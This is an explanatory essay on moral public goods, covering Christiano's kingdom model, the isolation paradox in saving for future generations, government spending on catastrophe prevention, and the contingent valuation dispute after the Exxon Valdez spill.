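# Moral public goods and the long-run future

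## What a moral public good is: the kingdom of nobles and peasants

A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, though none of them wants it enough to pay for it alone. The usual example is an end to extreme poverty. Many people in rich countries would accept some cost to achieve it, but one person's donation changes the total so little that keeping the money can seem better. Economists worked out the basic idea in the 1960s, in arguments about charity and taxation. The name dates from 2020, when Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used it in a blog post about an imaginary kingdom. More recently the idea has entered debates about the long-run future, because anyone who one day decides what happens in distant galaxies will mostly be choosing among things they will never see or use. People who care mainly about themselves, and only slightly about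 a goal they share, might still spend most of what they own on that goal if they could all act together.

### Public goods and free-riding

In economics, a public good is something one person can enjoy without leaving less for others, and that nobody can stop others from enjoying. One example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, is a streetlight. If Bob pays for it, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from walking home under it, and her walk uses up none of the light. A bowl of rice meets neither condition. A film in a cinema meets only the first, since the owner can turn people away at the door.

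Sally therefore has a reason to free-ride, which means enjoying the good while leaving others to pay for it. Suppose a radio station would cost 150 and Bob and Sally each value it at 100. If they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. If Bob pays for all of it, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. Each does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so they end up with no station, although both would have preferred to split the bill. Larger groups tend to have more trouble cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes David Hume's observation from 1739 that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share but a thousand cannot, because each "would lay the whole burden on others".

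How much of a public good should people buy? With bread, one buyer weighs one loaf against its price. With a public good everybody enjoys the same unit, so their valuations add up, and the station is worth building because 100 plus 100 exceeds 150. Many goods come in larger or smaller amounts, and then the efficient amount is the one at which the sum of everyone's marginal benefit equals the marginal cost:

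MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Each MB is what one person would give up for a little more of the good, and MC is what that little more costs. Paul Samuelson derived the condition in 1954. Someone who pays alone stops much sooner, when their own marginal benefit no longer covers the cost. Voluntary payment falls short by the difference between the two stopping points.

### Goods that people value without using

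Bob and Sally use the things they pay for, whereas a moral public good is a public good that people value because they care that it exists, whether or not they use it themselves. *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future*, a February 2026 paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives poverty relief, animal welfare, environmental protection, art and scientific inquiry as possible examples.

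People don't have to use such a good to get what they want from it, so there is no point at which to charge them. Users of ordinary public goods can often be charged. British ports once paid for lighthouses out of dues on the ships that docked there, and digital technology has let broadcasters lock out listeners who don't pay. Neither method works on someone who wants a famine to end, because he gets what he wants when it ends, whether he paid or not.

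There is also no natural limit on who benefits from a moral public good. Fire protection in Lower Manhattan does nothing for Californians, but a Californian can care about a famine on another continent. So more people might contribute, and each of them has more people to rely on to contribute instead.

Many goods are of both kinds. Preventing human extinction protects the people who pay for it, and it also makes possible future lives that they may value morally. Forethought grants that the distinction between the two kinds is not sharp.

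The paper distinguishes consensus goods, which everyone in a group values at least a little, from idiosyncratic goods, which only one person or a few people value. The clearest example of an idiosyncratic good is a person's own consumption. A problem arises when each person values their own idiosyncratic goods far more than the consensus good.

Warm glow is the private satisfaction of having given. It is easy to confuse with the satisfaction of knowing that the famine is over, but only the giver gets it, so Forethought counts it as a private good. Nobody can free-ride on another person's warm glow, whereas someone who only wants the famine to end can wait for others to end it.

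### The kingdom

In *Moral public goods*, Christiano (2020) imagined a kingdom with a million peasants and a thousand nobles. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants, so the nobles together take about 90 percent of all income. Each noble cares about the million peasants together as much as he cares about himself, so he gives each peasant a millionth of the weight he gives himself. Welfare is logarithmic in income, so every doubling of a person's income adds the same amount to their welfare, and a dollar adds 10,000 times as much to a peasant's welfare as to a noble's.

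Suppose one noble considers giving a dollar to a peasant. The peasant would gain 10,000 times as much welfare as the noble would lose, but the noble values the peasant's welfare only a millionth as much as his own. His own loss therefore matters 100 times as much to him as the peasant's gain, so he keeps the dollar.

Now suppose the king takes a dollar from every noble. Each still loses one dollar, but the peasants receive a thousand dollars, which each noble values at ten times what he paid. All the nobles favour the tax, even though the same values would have led each of them not to give the dollar on his own.

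How high a tax would they choose? Set a peasant's income at 1 and a noble's at 10,000. A tax at rate *t* on the nobles leaves each of them with 10,000(1 − *t*). It raises 10,000,000*t* in all, or 10*t* for each peasant, so every peasant ends up with 1 + 10*t*. A noble gives equal weight to his own welfare and to the average welfare of the peasants. Leaving out a constant, he wants the highest value of

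W(*t*) = ln(1 − *t*) + ln(1 + 10*t*)

The derivative is zero where 1/(1 − *t*) = 10/(1 + 10*t*), which gives *t* = 0.45.

| Tax on nobles | Noble's income | Peasant's income | W(*t*), the noble's gain over no tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 1 | 0 |
| 20% | 8,000 | 3 | 0.88 |
| 45% | 5,500 | 5.5 | 1.11 |
| 70% | 3,000 | 8 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 10 | 0 |
| 95% | 500 | 10.5 | −0.64 |

At 45 percent, the nobles as a group and the peasants as a group each have $5.5 million. This matches Christiano's remark that the nobles keep gaining from redistribution until the two classes have roughly equal total incomes. Samuelson's condition also holds at this point, if we count only the benefit that comes from the nobles' concern for the peasants. Each noble values a further dollar for the peasants at a tenth of a cent of his own money, so the thousand nobles together value it at exactly one dollar.

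The 90 percent tax that the post says the nobles prefer is roughly the highest they would support, rather than their favourite rate. One commenter worked out that the nobles will back a tax of up to 1 − *n*/*r*, where *n* is the number of peasants per noble and *r* is how many times richer a noble is than a peasant. Here that is 1 − 1,000/10,000, or 90 percent. At that rate, W(*t*) comes back down to zero and a noble is no better off than with no tax. The rate he would choose is always half that maximum.

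The same commenter was puzzled that the formula gives a tax of zero in a kingdom with a billion peasants per noble, where each noble is a billion times richer than a peasant. Christiano answered that with these preferences, the nobles want no further tax once they hold only half of all income. The case for the tax depends more on how much the nobles own as a class than on how much each one owns.

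The result is fragile in other ways too. One reader kept the incomes but made a dollar worth only 100 times as much to a peasant as to a noble. Each noble's dollar is split among a thousand peasants, so joint giving is then worth only a tenth as much to each noble as the dollar he gives, and the nobles reject it. Another reader supposed that a noble cares equally about himself, the nobility as a whole, and the peasants. His preferred tax rate then falls to about 27 percent, and if he cares ten times as much about the nobility as about the peasants, he wants no tax.

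The original result can hold with more modest numbers. Suppose there are a billion rich people and a billion poor people. Each rich person cares about himself five times as much as about all the poor together, and a dollar does 100 times as much for a poor person as for a rich one. A rich person who gives alone still values the gift at far less than it costs him. But if every rich person gives a dollar, each values the combined gift at 20 times what he paid, and they would support further taxes until a dollar did only five times as much for the poor as for the rich.

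### Two earlier versions

Milton Friedman had made the central point almost sixty years earlier in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). He wrote that the sight of poverty distressed him and that its relief benefited him equally whoever paid for it. People might all be willing to contribute, he argued, "provided everyone else did", but might not contribute as much without that assurance. Public pressure can provide the assurance in a small community, but mostly cannot in a large, impersonal one. Friedman, a lifelong critic of big government, accepted this as a justification for the state to guarantee everyone a minimum standard of living.

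He preferred a negative income tax, which pays people whose income falls below a threshold. With a threshold of $600 and a rate of 50 percent, someone with no income would receive $300. He saw no way to decide how generous the floor should be except by how much tax "the great bulk of us" were willing to impose on ourselves.

Friedman also limited the argument to a majority who tax themselves to help a poor minority. It does not support a majority who vote themselves money from an unwilling minority, and he could think of no safeguard against the first becoming the second except the voters' self-restraint. The argument also does not justify taking from the rich on grounds of justice, regardless of what the rich want.

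Hochman and Rodgers (1969), in *Pareto Optimal Redistribution*, turned the idea into a formal theory. An arrangement is Pareto optimal if no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. The standard approach to public finance treated redistribution as a question of ethics, separate from efficiency, because it seemed to help some people only at the expense of others. Hochman and Rodgers imagined Mutt, who earns $10,000 a year, and Jeff, who earns $3,000. If Mutt is happier when Jeff has more, a transfer can make both of them better off, and we can see this without comparing Mutt's welfare with Jeff's. With only two people, Mutt would probably give Jeff the money voluntarily. With many Mutts, each may leave the giving to the others, and Hochman and Rodgers suggested that this temptation to free-ride may be the reason for having a government at all.

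Hochman and Rodgers's results for larger groups depend on assuming that nobody free-rides, everyone has the same tastes, and taxes never discourage work. In one example, five people earn between $1,000 and $5,000, and each gives $100 to everyone poorer. The poorest gains $400 and the richest loses $400, which they assume the richest prefers. They admitted that real tastes differ, so an actual tax would fall short of the ideal because some of the people paying it would not care about people poorer than themselves.

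James Buchanan, a colleague, at first made an even broader case for redistribution but later turned against his own approach, according to *The Hardest of All the Problems*, a 2022 history of the theory. But the idea kept reappearing. In *The Simple Analytics of Progressive Income Redistribution*, Waldmann (2007) pointed out that redistribution can benefit everyone even if people give a stranger's well-being only 0.00001 of the weight they give their own.

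### Would some kind soul pay anyway?

Christiano was arguing against David Friedman, who claimed in *The Machinery of Freedom* that donations can help the poor just as well as taxes. Friedman reasoned that if nearly everyone wants a hungry man fed, someone will feed him without a politician's involvement. If most people oppose feeding him, politicians will do nothing, but someone in the minority still might feed him.

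This is plausible enough for one man and one meal, but it fails in the kingdom, because every noble wants the peasants to have more and none of them gives. Christiano concluded that the state's power to compel serves a real purpose here. He argued that anarchists need some other way to pay for public goods, or they have to accept that goods like poverty relief will be underfunded.

Christiano took the argument to support substantial redistribution, roughly 30 to 70 percent, but far less than the 99 percent that would nearly equalize incomes. He also thought it strengthened the case for states to fund things such as ecological preservation and the arts directly, whereas he had previously leaned towards giving people cash and letting them choose. Purely selfish people would lose a little. He said he would be happy to exempt them, but a tax office cannot identify them by asking.

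A commenter defended David Friedman by arguing that altruism is unevenly spread, so if the median voter supports food stamps, the quarter of the population who care most could probably pay for them without the state, as voluntary clubs and societies often have. Christiano replied by pointing to the gap between the altruism needed to support a tax and the altruism needed to give alone. In the kingdom, a noble favours a small tax once he gives each peasant more than a ten-millionth of the weight he gives himself, but he gives on his own only when that weight passes a ten-thousandth. The ratio between the two thresholds is 1,000, the number of nobles, and for the modern United States Christiano put it above a million. People do differ in how much they care about strangers, but they would have to differ enormously for the most altruistic quarter to be full of people who would give alone.

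The defence works better when applied to clubs of nobles who agree to give together. With the kingdom's numbers, any club of more than 100 nobles would benefit its members, so the other 900 or so need not take part. But each member would gain still more by dropping out while the rest kept paying, so the club needs some way to hold him to his promise.

A variation from the same discussion shows that the difficulty is free-riding. Suppose each noble cares only about the 1,000 peasants on his own land, and cares about them together as much as about himself. He then gives away almost half his income even without a tax. He is no more altruistic than before, but no other noble will look after his peasants if he doesn't.

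### The puzzle of foreign aid

Wei Dai, another commenter, raised a more damaging objection. If people see the end of extreme poverty as a public good, they should be pressing their governments to work together on it, as governments have tried to do on pollution, infectious disease and arms control. He saw very little of that. He suggested that people may care less about the poor than they say, or may value charity mainly as a chance to display virtue.

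Others mentioned the long-standing international target for rich countries to spend 0.7 percent of national income on aid. Wei Dai replied that nobody enforces the target, that aid from the main donor countries had fallen as a share of national income since 1960, and that the agreements had no visible effect. Christiano countered that coordination between countries is weak on almost every issue, and he doubted that governments were keeping their Paris climate commitments any better. If coordination is generally this weak, then weak agreements on aid are poor evidence about how much people care.

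The public goods account also predicts that a small country, which can hardly affect world poverty, should give little by itself, and that a large country should give somewhat more. Christiano imagined a set of rich countries whose citizens care equally about themselves, their country and the world. Each country might send 10 percent of its redistribution abroad when acting alone, although everyone would prefer a treaty that committed them all to 50 percent. But the most generous donors on the list that Wei Dai consulted were small countries: the United Arab Emirates, Norway, Luxembourg and Sweden, at around 0.9 percent of national income. Another commenter noted that small countries vary more than large ones, so one would expect to find them at both the top and the bottom of the list. But at the bottom he found Thailand, Taiwan, Russia and Romania, all of them larger than the four leaders.

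Christiano did not think this mattered much, and his argument about the nobles still holds. But he conceded that the small US aid budget means Americans don't care to spend much on aid, because the United States produces more than a fifth of the world's output and so could do nearly as much good acting alone as through a treaty. The kingdom example shows that people can care and still not give, but an observer can't use it to tell which people who give nothing are like the nobles and which are indifferent.

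### Giving as a share in a joint project

The kingdom example also leaves out voluntary giving. Its nobles give nothing unless the king makes them, but real people do give, usually in small amounts. Christiano thought this was a reason to stop modelling donors as consequentialists, people who judge an action only by its results.

Someone who gives a little to charity and keeps the rest might care about himself more than ten million times as much as about a stranger. In that case almost any donation is absurd, because no recipient values the money ten million times as much as he does. If he cares about himself less than that, he cares about himself less than 1 percent as much as about everyone else combined, because there are billions of strangers in the world. He should then gladly give up his whole future to make all their lives a little better, but hardly anybody would do that, and hardly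 anybody thinks almost every donation is absurd.

Christiano's alternative is that people give to end poverty the way they chip in for a local park. They want the result, see it as a group effort, and contribute a share even though that share alone achieves too little for them to care much about. This would explain why people talk about doing their part and feel guilty when they don't. It also treats gifts to a neighbourhood charity and gifts to distant strangers similarly, as contributions to joint projects of different sizes. Christiano thought committed utilitarians could learn from this too. If a group of them would all enjoy a communal space, each should help pay for it, even though neither self-interest nor a utilitarian calculation would justify any one payment. Later that year, in *Distributed public goods provision* (2020), he proposed a norm for funding public goods.

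Wei Dai preferred to model a person as a collection of factions, with the altruistic faction controlling a small part of the budget. Christiano agreed that this was better than fixed weights on oneself and others, but he thought it also needed the idea of a joint project, because a split budget does not explain why people talk about shares and duty. Warm glow or a concern for reputation would produce small, steady gifts equally well.

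A field experiment by Shang and Croson, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that people give partly to do their share, not purely for the results. Listeners to a public radio fund drive pledged more after hearing that another donor had made a large contribution. Someone who cared only about the station's total income would have had less reason to give after hearing this. However, donors to public radio use it themselves, and those who gave more may have just wanted to avoid looking stingy.

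## Saving for people not yet born

In 1961, a year before Milton Friedman published his argument about poverty, the economist Amartya Sen made a similar one about saving. Most people care at least a little about those who will live after them, and money invested today can make those later people richer. But one household's savings make little difference to the future, so a person may save little while wishing that society saved more. Sen called this the isolation paradox, because everyone would vote for a rule that made everyone save more, yet nobody would save more alone. Stephen Marglin developed the idea in 1963. On this view, the welfare of future people is a moral public good.

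### The isolation paradox

Suppose a thousand people each value a pound for future people at one penny of their own money, and a pound saved now becomes two pounds later. Someone who saves a pound alone gives up a pound for a result worth 2 pence to them. If a rule makes everyone save a pound, each person still gives up only one pound, but future people receive £2,000, which each person values at £20. So all of them would vote for the rule, even though none of them would save alone.

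Sen's original example has only two savers. As Karbowski (2016), in *Discussion on the Social Rate of Discount*, retells it, a woman can consume one unit now or save it and provide three units for people living in 20 years, when she will be dead. She values a unit for those people at 0.3 of a unit for herself, and a unit for another living person at 0.7. Saving alone would cost her 1 and give her 0.9, so she doesn't. Then a man offers to save a unit if she does. Together they would provide six units, worth 1.8 to her, at a cost of 1.7 (her own unit plus 0.7 for his). She would rather accept than have neither of them save, but she would do better still if he saved and she didn't:

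| Her net gain | He saves | He doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| She saves | 1.8 − 1.7 = 0.1 | 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 |
| She doesn't | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 | 0 |

In *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, Sen (1967) distinguished the isolation paradox from the assurance problem. In an assurance problem, each person would choose to save if all the others did, so people only need confidence in one another (Hammond 2008, *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*). In the isolation paradox, whatever the others do, each person is better off not saving, so a promise to save is worth little unless someone can enforce it. Friedman's account of giving to the poor describes an assurance problem, but Sen and Marglin thought that saving for the future was the harder case, an isolation paradox.

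### What the paradox requires

People must care about the result itself, whoever pays for it. A father who only wants to leave something to his own children gains nothing when strangers save. People must also care too little to save on their own, but enough that, for each of them, the benefit of everyone saving outweighs the cost of taking part.

That cost can include other people's sacrifices. Suppose each of the thousand also values another living person's pound at 2 pence. When a neighbour saves a pound, each person loses 2 pence on the neighbour's behalf and gains 2 pence from the £2 that future people receive, so they no longer care whether the neighbour saves. The rule now costs each person £20.98 but still brings them £20, so they vote against it. Christiano's nobles turned against the tax for the same reason when they cared a lot about other nobles.

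Nesje (2020), in *Cross-dynastic Intergenerational Altruism*, restates the general condition from Sen's 1967 paper, which is that people must favour themselves over their own heirs more strongly than they favour other living people over those people's heirs. The woman in Sen's example meets this condition because she values a unit for herself 3.3 times as much as a unit for a future person, but a unit for another living person only 2.3 times as much. She won't save alone if saving multiplies a unit by less than 3.3, but she wants other people to save if it multiplies a unit by more than 2.3. When the multiple is between 2.3 and 3.3, a large enough group of people like her would vote for a rule requiring them to save, even though none of them would save voluntarily.

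The values in these examples are also fixed, which can't be right for large amounts. As people saved more, they would have less to live on and would mind giving up each further pound more. Future people may also be richer than the people saving for them, a problem Sen discusses in a section headed "Rich they, poor us". If so, an extra pound does less for them, which weakens the case for making everyone save more.

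### Should governments discount the future less?

Economists took up the paradox because it bears on public investment. To compare costs now with benefits later, governments use a social discount rate, which *Choosing the Future* (Millner and Heal, 2021) defines as the rate at which the social value of a little extra consumption falls the later it comes. Over long periods, the choice of rate matters a great deal. US federal agencies had to use a rate of 10 percent when Robinson wrote *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1990). At that rate, a benefit of £1 million a century from now counts for about £73 today, compared with about £138,000 at 2 percent.

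One tradition takes the discount rate from the market. If private investments earn 5 percent, a public project that earns 3 percent looks like a waste of money. The isolation paradox seemed to justify a lower rate. Market rates reflect what people do when each saves alone, but people would all accept lower returns if everyone saved more, so a government acting for all of them should discount the future less than the market does.

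Warr and Wright (1981), in *The Isolation Paradox and the Discount Rate for Benefit-Cost Analysis*, rejected that last step. They built a three-period model in which people cared about later generations as the earlier writers had assumed. In this model, the right discount rate was the market rate, whether or not the paradox existed.

Even if people save too little, the market rate can still be the right discount rate for public projects, because private savers can undo what a government does. Suppose a couple plan to leave their children £100, and the government taxes them £10 to invest for the children. The couple can leave £90 instead. If the public project earns the market return, the children end up with what they would have had anyway, and if it earns less, they end up poorer. A lower discount rate would then lead the government to fund worse projects without increasing total saving.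 To increase saving, the government would need a measure that the couple couldn't offset, such as a minimum that every household had to save.

Using a model with an endless line of generations, Nesje reached the opposite conclusion. He argues that governments should lower any discount rate they infer from people's saving. His example starts with the 1.5 percent a year at which the economist William Nordhaus discounted future welfare. If people's concern for the next generation is 10 percent greater than their saving reveals, the rate falls to 1.2 percent, and if it is 20 percent greater, to 0.9 percent. But this calculation leaves out the possibility that public investment displaces private saving, as it did for the couple. The amount of displacement in practice matters a great deal, and people who leave no bequests cannot offset public investment by reducing them.

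Nesje also found that the problem lies mostly in the first few generations. Suppose two families each give a weight of 0.6 to their own children and 0.2 to the other family's, for a total of 0.8. A family that decides alone how much to save counts only the benefit to its own descendants, so its children get 0.6. Its grandchildren get 0.4, which is 0.6 × 0.6 through its own children plus 0.2 × 0.2 through the other family's children, who also give those grandchildren some weight. The weight is multiplied by 0.6 at the first step and about 0.67 at the second, and the multiplier then approaches the 0.8 that the families would use if they decided together. The later steps need little correction, but the shortfall from the early ones carries through to every later generation.

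### Paying to prevent catastrophes

Extra saving makes future people richer, but preventing a catastrophe may determine whether any future people exist. It also protects the people who pay for it. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley first ask how much prevention present citizens should want for their own safety, then add what those citizens would pay for the sake of later generations.

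They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Most of their risk figures come from Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival. In 2020 he estimated a 10 percent chance that AI would permanently destroy humanity's potential within a century, and a 3 percent chance that an engineered pandemic would. He put the chance of full-scale nuclear war at 5 percent. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one occurring is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17 percent. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 1.85 percent per decade. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five of every nine people, an average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

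Shulman and Thornley propose that the US government pay for prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and research on AI safety. They expect this to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. The items they list come to about $320 billion. More than nine-tenths of that would go to biological threats and at most $10 billion to AI, although AI makes up more than half of the risk they count.

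Shulman and Thornley assume that the package would lower the chance of a catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. US agencies value such gains by looking at what people pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation uses a range that starts at about $7 million. Even with this lowest figure and a steep discount rate of 7 percent, the benefit comes to $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans already alive in 2025, so the package would be worth buying even if nobody cared about future generations. On assumptions that Shulman and Thornley find more realistic (a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent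 discount rate), the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

The least supported assumption is how much the package would reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley say they lack the space to defend it in full, and ask the reader to find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand worlds like ours. On their cautious figures, the package breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. That is a small fraction of the estimated 1.85 percent risk, but if the true risk were only a tenth as large, the package would have to eliminate about a third of it. The AI estimate is also dated. Ord assumed an even chance of human-level AI by 2120, whereas machine learning researchers in a 2022 survey, which the chapter also cites, gave even odds by 2059. Earlier arrival would bring more of the danger into the next few decades.

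The case for spending on pandemics is firmer because it doesn't depend on predicting something unprecedented. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of another from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures would cost.

The government hasn't already funded the package, even though it is good value for money, because safety of this kind is an ordinary public good and most people free-ride on the few who campaign for it. Politicians also have little to gain from preventing disasters that few voters expect.

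### What people would pay for the future's sake

Some measures would do little for the people who pay for them. Shulman and Thornley's main example is a refuge, a large, well-equipped shelter whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilization. It would save few of the people now alive, but it might prevent the end of human history. In such cases, they want governments to count citizens' altruistic willingness to pay, which is what people would give up to uphold their moral commitments. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year each, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think would be enough for extensive refuges.

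This is Samuelson's rule again, applied to moral concern. But $1.65 billion is only about 4 percent of what the main package would cost each year, so most of the spending Shulman and Thornley recommend is justified by self-interest.

US agencies have sometimes counted moral concern of this kind. When the Department of Justice assessed a rule on access to buildings, it noted that the benefits would justify the costs even if people who didn't use wheelchairs were willing to pay only pennies each for others to have access. One objection is that people who care about others care about the costs those others bear as well as the benefits they receive, so counting both changes nothing. Shulman and Thornley accept this in general, but point out that future people won't have to pay for the refuges. Another objection is that moral causes belong to charities. Shulman and Thornley reply, much as Milton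 Friedman did, that some citizens may be willing to pay only if others do too.

### Why stop at what citizens would accept?

Longtermists, who are especially concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well, often make a more demanding argument. If it would be an overwhelming loss for future generations never to exist, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is worth an enormous sacrifice now. Shulman and Thornley think that a government acting on this view might pay researchers to stay away from slightly risky technologies, build sealed underground colonies, and cut pensions and medical care to fund both. Such a government would soon lose the support of most voters.

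They would have longtermists commit to the view that governments should spend only what passes a cost-benefit test, plus what citizens would pay out of moral concern. Longtermists may try to persuade people to care more about the future, but shouldn't push governments past what people would currently pay. This is partly out of respect for fellow citizens' preferences. It is also because the main package would help both present and future people, and it could be lost if voters feared that longtermists would abuse their influence and shut them out.

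Shulman and Thornley argue that the future loses little from this restraint, because the best ways to prevent extinction also save present lives cheaply and each further measure has less risk left to remove. In their illustration, an engineered pathogen has a 10 percent chance of spreading this decade and, if it spreads, a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer research would halve the first chance and early detection would halve the second. Either one alone removes half a percentage point, but adding the other removes only a quarter of a point more. Someone who thinks extinction would be an overwhelming loss may not find this reassuring, because even a small remaining difference in risk would matter enormously to them. For them, the case for restraint has to depend more on the argument that voters wouldn't accept anything stronger.

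Critics of the chapter reply that concern about extinction need not lead to such extreme policies. Many moral views treat the end of humanity as especially bad, sometimes because of what the present generation owes to the past, without demanding unlimited sacrifice. If many voters hold such views, their willingness to pay will reflect them, and the disagreement over spending may be small. Another criticism is that cost-benefit analysis may sway civil servants but bores or repels many voters and politicians. This is a good reason to campaign in other terms, such as duty or concern for future generations, but campaigners who do so could still accept the limit on spending.

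A harder problem is that, beyond what present people would pay for their own safety, future people count only as much as present people care about them. If Americans would pay 5 cents each instead of the assumed $5, the yearly budget for refuges would fall to $16.5 million, although future people would have just as much at stake. Shulman and Thornley are hopeful that concern can grow, and cite a 2019 study by Schubert, Caviola and Faber in which 23 percent of people judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The figure rose to 50 percent when the researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. But the respondents did not have to pay anything, and it is harder to design a survey that shows how much money people would really give up.

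## The Exxon Valdez oil spill: does caring that something exists count as a benefit?

The best-known attempt to find out what people would pay for something they will never use followed the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. On 24 March 1989 the tanker ran onto a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. The oil spread along more than 1,000 miles of shore, and scientists estimated that it killed between 75,000 and 150,000 birds. Economists have standard ways of valuing the income that fishermen lost and the holidays that tourists missed. But most of the Americans who minded about the spill had never been to the Sound and never would. Alaska wanted Exxon to pay for their loss too, so someone had to decide whether minding about the spill counted as a loss.

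### Existence value

Economists say that such people lose existence value, the value someone places on a thing's existence apart from any use they make of it. The economist John Krutilla introduced the idea in *Conservation Reconsidered* (1967). Nine years earlier, he had co-written a study of dams on the Snake River that treated the wild river's beauty as outside economics, as Banzhaf (2016) recounts in *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics*. Krutilla came to think that leaving out such values favoured dams. In 1967 he wrote that the survival of a grand landscape or a fragile ecosystem was "a significant part of the real income of many individuals". A dam that destroys one therefore leaves those people worse off, even if they would never have visited. He also saw that markets would protect too little wilderness, because people could free-ride on those who paid to preserve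 it.

The ecologist Aldo Leopold had complained that when people love a species with no market value, they "invent subterfuges to give it economic importance". Krutilla thought this was unnecessary because people's love for the species already gave it economic value.

In 1989 a US appeals court upheld the principle that polluters could owe compensation for damaging something people valued simply because it existed, provided that someone could measure the loss reliably.

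### Asking people to vote on a tax

People who value the Sound from a distance don't buy tickets or boats, so researchers can't infer what it is worth to them from their spending and have to ask them. In a contingent valuation survey, researchers describe a public good and ask people what they would pay for it. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (1992) carried out one for the state and reported the results in *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values*.

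The researchers spent 18 months on the questionnaire, running focus groups and four pilot surveys. Interviewers then completed 1,043 interviews in homes across the country, with a response rate of 75 percent. The random sample happened to include no Alaskan households, so the answers reflect almost no use of Prince William Sound. Each interview took about 40 minutes. The interviewer described the spill with maps and photographs, but showed no pictures of oiled birds, and told respondents that no bird species faced extinction and that bird numbers should recover within three to five years.

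The interviewer then described a plan to prevent another such spill. For ten years, two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound, and each household would pay towards this through a single federal tax. Before asking for a vote, the interviewer listed some good reasons for voting no, such as having more important uses for the money. Different respondents faced different prices:

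| Tax per household | For | Not sure | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 67% | 3% | 30% |
| $30 | 52% | 9% | 39% |
| $60 | 51% | 6% | 44% |
| $120 | 34% | 7% | 59% |

Each respondent then voted again, at a higher price if they had voted yes and a lower one if they had voted no. People tend to distrust a second price, which pulls the estimates down. Using both votes, Carson and his colleagues estimated that the median household would pay $31. Across about 90 million households, that came to $2.8 billion.

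The median is the largest tax that would win a majority. Samuelson's condition adds up everyone's valuations, so it uses the mean, which is higher because a minority would pay a lot. *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003), a later analysis, counted only the lowest sum consistent with each household's votes and found a mean of $53.60 and a national total of $4.87 billion. Fitting a curve to the votes gave a mean of about $79 and a total of $7.19 billion. By contrast, Jerry Hausman, a leading critic of these surveys, and two colleagues valued the lost days of recreation in the Sound at $4 million.

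Carson and his colleagues also thought their figure was low because it measured what people would pay to prevent the damage. The public owned the Sound, so the proper question was how much compensation people would accept for the damage, which is usually a higher sum. But people find it hard to take seriously an offer to buy their consent to an oil spill.

Exxon settled with the state and federal governments for $1 billion, so no court ruled on the survey. The company also spent more than $2 billion on responding to the spill and restoring the area. The Coast Guard later introduced escorts much like the ones in the questionnaire. When a tanker with faulty steering came within about 100 feet of hitting rocks, one of these escorts pushed it away.

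### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Critics doubted that the answers measured the value of the Sound at all. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked people what they would pay to stop migrating birds from dying in oil-filled ponds (*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, 1992, reissued 2010). The average answer was $80 among people told that the measure would save 2,000 birds, $78 among those told 20,000 and $88 among those told 200,000.

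Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch found something similar when they asked people in Vancouver what they would pay for better equipment and staff for rescue work. The median was $25 among people asked only about this. It was $1 among people who had first said what they would pay for a wide range of environmental services, and then for disaster preparation, which included rescue work. Yet the whole range was worth only $50 to this second group. In *Valuing Public Goods* (1992), Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that people were buying "moral satisfaction", a form of warm glow, and that a small cause can supply it about as well as a large one. In *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* (1994), Kahneman and Ritov compared what one group would pay towards various causes with how satisfying another group thought it would be to contribute. The two measures ranked the causes in much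 the same order. We would expect this if people were buying satisfaction, but also if they found it more satisfying to give to causes they valued more.

If the critics are right, the problem also affects Christiano's example. His nobles favoured a tax because each valued a thousand dollars for the peasants a thousand times as much as one dollar. If they had valued the two gifts about equally, as people seemed to value saving different numbers of birds, giving together would have been no better for them than giving alone.

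Diamond and Hausman (1994), in *Contingent Valuation*, proposed a test for surveys that ask people what they would pay. One group says what it would pay to clean up a lake, a second group says what it would pay to clean up another lake once the first is clean, and a third says what it would pay to clean up both. The first two amounts should add up to the third. Diamond and Hausman knew of no survey that had passed a test of this kind, and concluded that contingent valuation was unfit for assessing damages or for public decisions.

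Both sides had interests in the outcome. Diamond, Hausman and Kahneman all gave evidence on behalf of oil and chemical companies, according to *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, a defence of the method. They gave it to a panel of six experts, led by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, which the US government had asked to judge the dispute. Solow and another panel member had advised the Alaska study.

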